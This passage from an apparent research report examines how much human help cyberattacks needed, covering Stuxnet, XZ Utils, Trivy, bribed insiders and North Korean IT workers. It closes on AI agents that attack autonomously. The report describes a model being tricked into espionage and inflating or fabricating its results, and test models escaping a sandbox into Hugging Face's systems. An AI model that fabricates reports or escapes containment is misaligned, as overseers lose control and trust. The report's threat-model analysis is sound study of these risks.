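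Boden's case counts as deliberate presence because he had to be within radio range, although he never had to enter a pumping station. He also knew the system from his old job and had the equipment to communicate with it. The Polish attackers faced a similar obstacle, a private radio network with no direct route from the internet. But that network ran over mobile-phone masts and let any device connect to any other, so they could reach it through a hacked wind farm instead of driving within range as Boden did.

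| Attack | Way in | Human step | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Radio, from a car | Deliberate presence | About 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | Faults recurred for about two months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Emailed documents, then stolen passwords | Remote deception | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Not established | Unknown | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour |
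| Saudi plant, 2017 | Over a network; first step not established | Unknown | Two emergency shutdowns | No settled public figure |
| Lviv, 2024 | Probably a flaw in a router | None known | Over 600 buildings without heating | Almost two days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Internet-facing remote-access devices | None known; source of the passwords unclear | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | No power cut to recover from |
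| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | A wind farm, then a private mobile network | None known; source of the passwords unclear | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage, no customers affected |

### Does physical damage require physical access?

Attacks on machinery with any network connection did not need people on site. The 2015 Ukrainian outage required employees to open an attachment, and there is no public evidence that an attacker or helper was on site in any of the later cases. Seven attacks are too few to support a percentage, and they include only those that became public. But one well-documented case is enough to show that attackers can interrupt operations without an attacker or helper on site, and there are several.

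Lasting destruction is rarer, and the remote examples are mostly small. The Polish attackers entered the smaller plant through a controller, which they damaged so badly that a forensic laboratory could not recover any data from it. The damage was permanent, but the controller was replaceable. In 2014, Germany's federal office for information security described a far more serious attack. Attackers had used deceptive emails to enter a steelworks' office network, moved on to its production systems and left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage. The agency published only a few paragraphs and never named the company, so outsiders cannot check the details.

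In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid, using only commands sent to a relay. So physical limits probably don't explain why remote destruction is rare. It may have more to do with what attackers wanted and how well they understood the machinery. In 2016, for example, attackers tried to disable protective relays near Kyiv but failed because of their own errors.

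Malware can also cause physical harm indirectly, by leading victims to build the fault themselves. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, malware used in an attack in 2005, before any known version of Stuxnet was in circulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, it spread by itself and altered the results of high-precision calculation software. An engineer who trusted those results could make a flawed part without any attacker touching the factory.

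By contrast, Stuxnet, the only well-documented case of malware sabotaging equipment behind a real air gap, needed a person to carry every version across. In 2007 that person apparently worked for the attackers, but by 2009 it was probably a contractor's employee doing routine work.

People on site did more to limit the damage than to cause it. Ukrainian crews closed the breakers by hand, and Polish operators reloaded their controllers while the intruders were still active. An attacker with no one at the plant can do little to prevent such repairs, which helps explain why the interruptions lasted hours or days. To cause longer disruption remotely, an attacker has to break equipment that takes months to replace.

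It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Estimates put the number of centrifuges it destroyed at about a thousand, but Langner cautions that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected, and that some of the failures may have had other causes. Iran was used to centrifuges breaking, and in the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in storage.

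## How much human work lay behind supply-chain attacks?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target by first compromising a product, supplier or service the target relies on. Stuxnet reached its target this way, through Iranian contractors, and needed people to carry the malware. In seven well-known attacks through software suppliers since 2020, there is no public evidence that anyone visited a supplier, took a bribe or carried in a device. The attackers deceived someone remotely in one case and probably in another, and a third needed no human step. In the other four, nobody has publicly established how the attackers got into the first supplier. Tampering with physical goods, by contrast, requires someone to handle them.

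### What Verizon's 48% measures

Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches in its 2026 edition, up from 30% a year earlier and roughly half that the year before. The figure combines three relations between a victim and a supplier:

- The supplier made a product the victim uses. The attackers enter through a flaw in it, or through a backdoor (a hidden way in) that they planted at the supplier.
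- The supplier holds the victim's data. The attackers break into the supplier, or log in to its service with the victim's stolen account, as they did to customers of the cloud-data company Snowflake.
- The supplier has a connection to the victim's network. The attackers break into the supplier and go on from there, as in the theft from the American retailer Target more than a decade ago.

None of these requires a human step, and the first often involves no attack on the supplier. If a gang exploits an unpatched flaw in a company's email server, the breach usually counts as third-party because another company wrote the software. Among breaches other than errors and misuse, 31% began with an exploited flaw, which is about 6,200 cases, or just over a quarter of all breaches. Most of these count as third-party, so they make up between 14 and 28 of the 48 percentage points in the third-party figure.

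They probably explain much of the increase too, since their share rose by 11 points in the same year. Verizon traces many of the cloud breaches that made headlines in 2025 to missing multi-factor authentication or accounts with too many permissions. Somebody had been careless, but the attackers didn't need that person to do anything for them. Only individual cases can show how much human work an attack took.

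### Two years of patience at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools included in most Linux systems. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish volunteer, maintained it almost alone, deciding what went into the code and publishing new versions.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small improvement, and more followed. In spring 2022 accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, which had hardly any other trace online, began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressing Collin to hand over to someone with more time. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby, that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Most researchers think the complainers belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, though nobody has proved it.

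By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and that March published a new version. Jia Tan spent the following months preparing for the backdoor. In one request, Jia Tan persuaded the people running a Google service that tests open-source software for bugs to switch off a feature that might have exposed it.

Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding it in files that looked like test data for the compression tool. The script that unpacked it was in the published release but not in the code that volunteers normally read. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library, so the backdoor would have let anyone with the attackers' secret key run commands on those systems without logging in. Jia Tan and another account then asked several Linux projects to adopt the new version quickly. These requests may have sped up adoption by a few weeks,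 but the projects would probably have taken the update anyway.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that each took about half a second longer than it should have. Freund also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to the XZ library and published the findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoored versions had been out for about five weeks and had reached mainly test editions of Linux, and no one has identified a victim.

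There is no public record that Collin ever met Jia Tan. Jia Tan won his trust over the internet with useful code, patience and an offer to take over tiring work. An attacker without a body could have done the same. A name and an email address were enough for more than two years, though recruiting a helper or winning a colleague's confidence may seem to require meeting in person and a shared history.

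Open-source software is an unusually easy place to gain trust remotely, though. Its contributors often work together for years without meeting, and they judge one another mostly by their code. Someone trying to befriend an engineer at a weapons laboratory would find it harder to explain why they could never meet in person.

The label for this case is remote deception, because the attackers depended on Collin, whom they had deceived. As far as anyone knows, Jia Tan was a persona the attackers operated themselves. If it turned out that they had hired a programmer to play the part, Jia Tan would be a planted insider and the label would change to willing helper.

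Attackers can also get into a project much faster. In March 2026 they took over axios, a popular package for JavaScript programmers, after deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, for about two weeks. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's account. The attackers posed as a real company's founder, whose likeness they had cloned, and invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace with channels and staff profiles. They then held a Microsoft Teams meeting that seemed to have several participants. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control.

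The axios attackers published two malicious versions of the package. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes, and both versions were removed within three hours. The XZ attackers were trusted enough to make changes without raising suspicion, and their backdoor lasted five weeks. These are only two cases, but a long deception seems to help attackers stay hidden more than it helps them get in.

### Updates, tokens and a worm

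The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, exploited the trust customers place in software updates. The American and British governments attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers got into SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, a program for monitoring networks. When SolarWinds built a new version of Orion, their malware swapped in a backdoored file, so the company signed and distributed the backdoor itself. Up to 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

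Installing a genuine update is routine use of a computer, so it does not count as a human step on the customers' part. SolarWinds never publicly settled how the attackers first got in, though it considered several explanations, including a guessed password and a flaw in another company's software.

The 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes business telephone software, went through two suppliers. North Korean attackers had tampered with a trading program on the website of its maker, Trading Technologies. A 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer, and the attackers used the employee's credentials to get into 3CX and infect its desktop app. This case is borderline because the employee chose to run an infected program, but it also counts as routine use, since the program was a real product from its maker's website and no message is known to have lured the employee there. It is not known how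 the attackers got into Trading Technologies or how many of 3CX's roughly 600,000 customers were victims, although Kaspersky found a further backdoor on fewer than ten machines.

In August 2025 attackers copied data from more than 700 organisations without needing them to install anything. Many companies had connected Drift, a chat tool from the American firm Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-sharing site GitHub for several months, and eventually reached the tokens that gave Drift access to those records without a password. They used these tokens to copy the data. Verizon counts this as a combination of two supplier relations, since Salesloft lost the tokens and Salesforce held the data. Mandiant, which calls the group UNC6395, found that it ran automated scanners over the stolen data to look for more passwords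 and keys. Salesloft has not publicly explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, automated the spread as well. It infected packages on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code. When a developer installed one, the worm searched the computer for credentials and used them to infect other packages that developer could publish. It reached more than 500 packages, but nobody has a reliable count of the organisations affected. The first victim may have fallen for an email imitating npm, or the attackers may have used credentials stolen in an earlier attack.

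### People who approved a theft

In February 2025 North Korean attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, using separate hardware devices that held the keys. The attackers could not copy those keys over a network or press the buttons on the devices themselves.

The attackers instead went through Safe{Wallet}, the service whose web page Bybit's staff used to prepare transfers. A Safe developer downloaded a software project, probably because someone had sent it under a pretext, and it infected the developer's laptop. The attackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, so investigators could not establish exactly what happened. The attackers used the laptop to get into Safe's cloud account and change the web page's code. Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer on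 their screens, but their devices signed an instruction that handed over the wallet.

Their approval was a human step and, unlike most such steps, it was probably needed unless the attackers could exploit a flaw in the devices or the wallet's code. The attackers deceived the staff through a false display rather than an email or a call, but remote deception is still the closest label. In effect, the staff carried the attackers' instruction across a gap, as the embassy workers with USB drives did.

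An even larger theft, from the exchange Binance in October 2026, also began with remote deception. Binance said attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered advertising tool to reach its engineers' computers (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). The breach began in June, more than four months before the theft.

### Trivy, the widest-reaching case of 2026

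The attack on Trivy cost less than the Binance theft, but it reached many more organisations and its first step is better documented. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Programmers often run it inside the automated systems that build and publish their code, which hold passwords and keys to many other systems.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first intrusion to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured automation on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* attributes the theft to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. Aqua noticed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

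On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the access that remained to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect 76 of 77 version labels of a related tool to code that stole credentials. The theft happened before the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers returned three days later.

The European Commission was one of the victims, having received the altered program through normal update channels. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on the first day. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 departments and other EU bodies. Neither account mentions anyone being deceived, so every known stage used only software. It isn't clear whether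 TeamPCP ran the bot or got the access from whoever did.

Estimates of the TeamPCP campaign's size measure different things. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports Mandiant's figure of more than 1,000 affected cloud-software environments. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) gives more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations, but the malicious code may never have run at many of them. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) gives no total.

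Software alone can be enough to get into a supplier. The FBI warns that TeamPCP takes over package publishers' accounts by exploiting expired domains in their recovery email addresses. In May the group entered the build system of TanStack, another JavaScript project, without a stolen credential and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. In November 2026 another attacker exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing versions of web pages, and delivered malicious code through at least 178 popular sites for about 16 hours (Cimpanu, 2026, *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites*). A purely digital agent could in principle use any of these routes.

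### Routers and pagers

Tampering with physical goods requires a different sort of work. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from America's National Security Agency in 2013 describe how its staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers. They took them to a secret site, opened the boxes, installed hidden implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Delivery workers unknowingly carried the altered equipment to the customers, and after that the agency could work over a network.

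Attackers could also take control of a router without intercepting it. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC5807, that broke into telecommunications companies' internet-facing network equipment and used its built-in functions to copy traffic. An intelligence service would have more reason to intercept equipment bound for a network it could not reach from outside.

The pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024 are a clearer example of the limits of software alone. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, through front companies. A message then set off the explosives. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two children, and injured more than 2,000.

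The pager attack was sabotage rather than an intrusion, since the attackers did not need to break into anyone's network. They could have done much of the preparation remotely, including the websites and the sales correspondence. But somebody had to make the explosive, fit it into the batteries and ship the finished pagers. Malware can misuse energy already in a machine, as Stuxnet did with spinning rotors, but it cannot add an explosive. At worst, it might have made an ordinary pager's battery overheat or catch fire.

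### The cases by stage

The table lists the labels for the seven software cases and the intercepted routers. It omits the pagers because they were not an intrusion.

| Case | Into the first supplier | From supplier to targets | First known human step | Organisations reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown | Software only | None | Up to 18,000 received the backdoor; about 100 companies and nine agencies attacked further |
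| 3CX, 2023 | Unknown | Software only | None | Unknown |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Remote deception | Remote deception | Maintainer gave Jia Tan control | No known victims |
| Bybit, 2025 | Probably remote deception | Remote deception | Developer ran an infected project | One robbed |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Unknown | Software only | None | More than 700 |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Unknown | Software only | None established | Unknown; over 500 packages infected |
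| Trivy, 2026 | Software only | Software only | None | More than 1,000 cloud environments |
| Intercepted routers | Deliberate presence | Unwitting courier | Agency staff altered the equipment | Unknown |

Five of the seven software attacks went from supplier to targets without a human step, but only Trivy counts as software-only from start to finish. Attackers deceived people in two to six of the seven cases, depending on how many of the four unknown entries were remote deception. An insider could also be behind one of the unknowns.

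These cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so the tally is not a rate. Attacks that reach hundreds of organisations at once are more likely to become famous, and software can reach that many with almost no extra effort. If a spy entered a small supplier's office or bribed its contractor to reach a single customer, the case would be much less likely to become public. The XZ Utils backdoor was found only because one engineer looked into a half-second delay, and a better-written backdoor might still be in place.

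## What do attackers get from recruited and planted insiders?

None of the seven software attacks is known to have involved a bribe or a planted employee, but investigators of other intrusions have found both. Most bribed insiders gave attackers a working login, which other attackers have stolen or obtained by deception. Planted insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers, usually depended on someone in the target country to look after a laptop.

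### How common malicious insiders are

Among the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant identified how attackers first got in, 6% involved entry through a malicious insider, up from 5% in 2024. Both figures are rounded, so the real increase could be from almost nothing to two percentage points. More than half of these insiders were North Korean IT workers using false or stolen identities. The rest accounted for at most about 3% of these investigations. They included employees and contractors whom criminals had bribed for credentials or other access, and some of those bribes led to data theft and attempted extortion.

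Insiders accounted for 14% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated, a larger share than in its cases overall. This is partly because attackers rarely got into cloud services by exploiting software flaws (6% of cloud cases, against 32% overall), so other routes made up more of the total. Among intrusions that didn't begin with an exploit, insiders accounted for about 9% overall and 15% in the cloud. The remaining gap may exist because anyone with a valid account can usually reach a cloud service from anywhere, which makes a login more valuable.

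### How the North Korean scheme works

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, which believe they are hiring someone local. The best-documented helper is Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. That July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Her case shows how the scheme works:

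1. A worker outside the United States applied for a remote job as a software developer, using the name and details of a real American.
2. The company interviewed the applicant remotely, checked the stolen identity and posted a laptop to what it thought was the new employee's home.
3. The laptop went to Chapman's house. She connected it to the internet there, and the worker controlled it from abroad, so the company saw someone logging in from Arizona.
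4. The company paid the wages. As Schneier notes in *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (2025), Chapman put the workers' paychecks through her own accounts and received a share.

The North Korean scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023. The workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*. Gerut (2025) puts their pay at $17.1 million, an average of about $55,000 per company. The jobs had six-figure salaries, which means many of the workers can't have lasted a full year.

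Fortune (2025) reported that Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help. That is about 1% of the wages, or roughly $59,000 a year. She claimed to have helped unwittingly, but she kept notes on which company and identity went with each laptop.

The worker's part of the scheme ran entirely over a network, and most of the money could move that way too. But somebody had to receive the laptop in person, plug it in and restart it when it froze. A commercial mail-forwarding company might have accepted the parcel, but would not normally have set up the laptop and left it running for months.

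Chapman hosted more than 90 machines and shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. For the shipped devices, about a third of the total, the workers needed an American postal address but not an American host, perhaps because they could disguise the laptops' location in some other way.

Some employers also want to see the person they are hiring. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, showed his own American passport on a video call to get a programming job on a government aviation contract, and someone in China did the work. Vong got jobs at 13 companies this way, and they paid more than $970,000 in all. The workers in Chapman's case also applied to two federal agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, but failed to get in. Federal jobs usually require applicants to give fingerprints in person, though it is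 unclear whether this stopped them.

In a statement on Chapman's sentencing, an official said North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens" (carried by WYSU, 2025). That overstates the case for North Korean hacking as a whole, but it is largely right about jobs that come with a laptop. A company that lets staff work on their own computers removes most of the need for a host.

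The initial access counts as willing helper because the worker is a planted insider. Chapman was also a willing helper, and her role counts as deliberate presence too because she knowingly handled the companies' equipment. If most of the workers Mandiant encountered used hosts like her, as many as one in twenty of the entries it identified involved someone handling the target's equipment. Laptop hosting would then be far more common than USB sticks or planted devices in the same caseload, though Mandiant counts it under insiders and does not give the number of hosts.

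Attackers don't seem to need to meet a host to recruit one. According to Chapman's indictment, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of their company.

Most of these workers seem to want the wages, but a few have used their access for something else. American prosecutors allege that North Koreans hired by a blockchain company in Atlanta stole more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency in 2022, including a related theft from a second company. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company in Florida, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The new employee started loading malware as soon as the laptop was connected. KnowBe4's security software detected the malware, and the company says the worker did not access any of its data.

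### What bribes have bought

The prices in publicly known bribery cases vary enormously.

| Case | Price | What the insider was to provide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | $500,000, later $1 million | Details of the network, and running malware on it | The employee reported the offer; no intrusion |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Allegedly about $200 per photographed customer record | Customer records | Data on about 69,000 customers stolen; expected cost of $180–400 million |
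| C&M Software, 2025 | About R$15,000 ($2,800) in two payments | A login, then commands run on the company's system | About $140 million stolen from banks' accounts |
| BBC, 2025 | 15%, later 25%, of a ransom | A login and security code, and running a script | The reporter refused; no intrusion |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | $25,000, according to the attackers | Screenshots and login tokens | The company fired the employee and says nobody breached its systems |

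The Tesla recruiter, Egor Kriuchkov, took the greatest risk. He flew from Russia to Nevada in the summer of 2020 to see a Russian-speaking employee of Tesla's battery factory, and took the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe before making the offer. His associates planned to flood Tesla's network with traffic as a distraction while their malware copied data, then demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles that August. He pleaded guilty and spent about ten months in custody.

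In July 2025, someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa spent a few days trying to recruit the BBC cybersecurity reporter Joe Tidy, communicating only through Signal. The recruiter suggested that the ransom could run to tens of millions and offered half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, as a deposit. When Tidy stalled, his phone filled with requests to approve a login he had not attempted. The BBC cut off his access as a precaution, and the recruiter eventually deleted the account.

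C&M Software connects Brazilian banks to the central bank's instant-payment system. One of its IT employees told police that a man who already knew where he worked approached him outside a bar in São Paulo in March 2025. After that, the employee dealt with the group by phone and message. He sold his login for R$5,000 and received another R$10,000 for running commands the group sent him, and a motorcycle courier delivered the cash. By his account, he met a recruiter once, and the offer made at that meeting could have come by message.

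Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, had outsourced part of its customer support to a company in India. Criminals bribed some of the support staff to hand over customers' names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. A lawsuit alleges that one worker photographed as many as 200 records a day with a phone. The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. It is unclear from public reports whether any of the recruiters met the staff in person.

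The C&M employee's first payment, about $920, is close to what access brokers charge for a way into a company. His total reward was about one fifty-thousandth of what the thieves stole. The price seems to have depended more on what he would accept than on what the access was worth. The two largest offers in the table failed, but two cases are too few to show whether high offers deter people.

The table probably misrepresents bribery in general. The Tesla and BBC attempts made the news because the employees who were approached reported them. If an employee just deletes such a message, the attempt goes unrecorded.

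### The theft from Binance

The largest theft in this period, of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, involved no known bribe. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, as Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The FBI had earlier blamed the same group for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies involvement.

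Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October suggested that the attackers had come in through one engineer's laptop. By 3 November, after further investigation, the company had identified several computers compromised over five months.

The attackers first compromised the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, where the exchange keeps its cryptocurrency. In June he searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset his credentials. But by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with, as Constantin explains in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

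In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company wrote to him on a recruitment platform. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software missed.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. If that tool could already act on colleagues' machines, hijacking it gave the attackers much of what a dishonest colleague could have offered. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. They emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes. Greig's later article, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*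 (2026), describes almost $400 million leaving first, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, then about 50 more transactions. Binance lost time because it had no ready procedure for revoking the attackers' access.

In its first statement, Binance reported no sign of leaked private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, since they could get the signing service to use them. They also didn't have to fool a group of approvers, which they had done at Bybit.

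Both ways into the engineers' computers count as remote deception, and the later stages up to the theft count as software only. Whoever appeared on the video call may have been a real person, but the call did not require anyone to be near the victim.

People probably helped the thieves cash out. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If that happened here, the launderers were willing helpers. The transfers looked automatic. The blockchain-analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving on every 25 seconds. Elliptic's Tom Robinson thought people were overseeing a program and did not think an AI agent was in charge. A thief content to hold and spend cryptocurrency might not need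 launderers like these, but would still have to keep the money from being frozen. About $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen by 3 November.

Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, many of them through fake jobs or tampered software. So perhaps one attempt in 58 led to the theft. The attackers wasted some preparation on the rest, whereas Kriuchkov went to jail after one failed attempt.

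Earlier in 2026, suspected North Korean groups stole about $290 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform unrelated to the chat tool of the same name, using fake companies and, allegedly, actors. The case would count as deliberate presence if the actors met Drift's people face to face. It would count as remote deception if they appeared only on screen, even though the attackers had hired people to do it.

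### Were the insiders needed?

Of the things an insider supplies, credentials are the easiest to get by other means. As soon as the reporter hesitated in his conversation with Medusa's supposed recruiter, someone bombarded him with login requests, hoping he would approve one and let them into his account. Attackers also routinely steal passwords like the C&M employee's. A stolen password might not have been enough there, because he also ran commands on the system. But the group told him what to run, so they already understood the system and might have been able to run the commands themselves from his account.

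The plan for Tesla did not really depend on an insider's physical access either. The employee could have delivered the malware by plugging in a USB stick or by opening an email attachment, and attackers regularly trick people into opening attachments. His knowledge of the network may have been worth more, because the group wanted it to tailor the malware. At Binance, the attackers got comparable knowledge from the first engineer's infected computer, where they learned whom to deceive next. But malware can only copy what people have written down, while a recruited employee could also explain why a machine is set up in an odd way.

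Coinbase's attackers bribed support staff for records that the staff looked at all day. Malware on a support worker's computer could have taken screenshots of those records, and the attackers could have tricked a worker into installing it. A bribed worker could photograph the screen with a phone, which the company's computers don't record. This made the bribe harder to detect than the alternatives, but it probably wasn't necessary.

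An insider can also give approval, such as signing off a payment or confirming a colleague's identity. None of the five bribery cases clearly depended on this. At Bybit, the attackers deceived the approvers instead of bribing them. Deceiving approvers is harder if they check the payment details on a separate device, and attackers might then need a dishonest approver. One would not be enough where the rules require three approvals.

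Physical presence was the only thing in this case that software could not have replaced. The employers' laptops had to be in the United States, with somebody to look after them. But the workers needed Chapman so that they could keep a job for months. An attacker who wanted only to get into one of those 309 companies, not to earn a salary, could have tried to deceive an existing employee instead.

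These judgements are about companies that other criminals also reach remotely. A bribed employee may be far more useful to attackers at an organisation where logins work only inside the building or only with a security key that the owner must touch. None of the bribery cases in the table is known to have involved such an organisation.

### Do insiders matter more than their share suggests?

Some security specialists would object that case counts understate the insider problem. In their view, insiders do more damage than other attackers because they already have access and know what is valuable, and companies miss many of them because their activity looks like ordinary work.

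Insiders can do a lot of damage for what attackers spend on them. But C&M's loss and the top estimate for Coinbase total about $540 million, less than a tenth of what attackers took from Binance through deception and software. A few famous cases can't establish the average damage from either kind of attack, but they do show that attackers can steal enormous sums without a dishonest employee.

North Korea uses both planted workers and hacking, so its income allows a better comparison. Its IT workers bring in up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune. Suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 to 2026, according to the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, cited by Greig. That is about $2.2 billion a year. Without the Binance theft, the largest, it is about $1.1 billion, still nearly twice the highest estimate for wages. The two sources of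 income overlap, since some workers have stolen cryptocurrency or could have passed access to hackers. North Korea also keeps less than the amount stolen, because launderers take a cut and exchanges freeze some funds, and wages are steadier. But these figures give no reason to think that planted workers are North Korea's most profitable route.

There is more evidence for the argument that insiders are harder to detect. The North Korean workers whom Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions, and several went unnoticed for more than a year. However, the median for espionage cases was also 122 days, and most spies in the public record got in remotely. Patient attackers who avoid easily detected malware seem to stay hidden about equally well whether or not the target employs them. This comparison covers only attackers who were eventually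 caught, and insiders could be more likely than remote spies to escape detection entirely.

Mandiant would most likely have counted undetected bribery among the 9% of cases it attributes to stolen credentials, because a sold password looks much like a stolen one. If employees had secretly sold all of those passwords, insiders would account for 15% of the investigations and 30% of the cloud cases. Both figures are far too high as estimates, because criminals have huge supplies of passwords from malware and old leaks. The percentages also leave out cases in which nobody found how the attackers got in, and insiders could be behind some of those.

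So the true share is probably somewhat above 6%, but insiders would be the usual way into ordinary companies only if a great deal of bribery went undiscovered. The objection is stronger for intelligence services, whose recruits rarely appear in commercial investigators' files. The AIVD's recruit at Natanz, for example, gave the attackers entry to the site and repeated visits, which a login could not have provided.

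## How far have AI agents got on their own, and can they get people to do the rest?

AI agents have broken into real organisations without help from anyone there, mostly through weak passwords and other basic security gaps. In experiments they have also deceived people remotely about as well as human experts, though the best-documented real attempt failed. There is much less evidence that an agent could get someone to do physical work. Russian handlers have hired arsonists through messaging apps, but those handlers were human. The best-known physical jobs that AI agents have arranged were legal and had human backing.

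### A spying campaign in which a model did most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one in six targets if that means about five.

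Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People made the decisions at four points:

1. They chose the targets.
2. Once the model had mapped a target's systems and found a flaw, they approved the attack.
3. They authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network.
4. They approved which data to take.

Between these points the model worked for hours at a time. In one example it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another it spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. In these examples, people spent about 3–6% as long as the model. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10–20%, which presumably includes other work, such as setting up each campaign.

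These decisions don't count as human steps, because the remote attackers made them. Anthropic doesn't describe the attackers visiting the targets or deceiving anyone there, so, based on the public evidence, the intrusions used only software.

It is less clear that the model could have managed without supervision. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers also had to trick Claude into helping by posing as security firm employees testing defences, which would not be necessary with a misaligned agent working for itself.

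State-backed groups may since have gone further. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is an American defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject.

### Models under test that entered real systems

Other models have since broken into real organisations without anyone approving each step and without their developers intending it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

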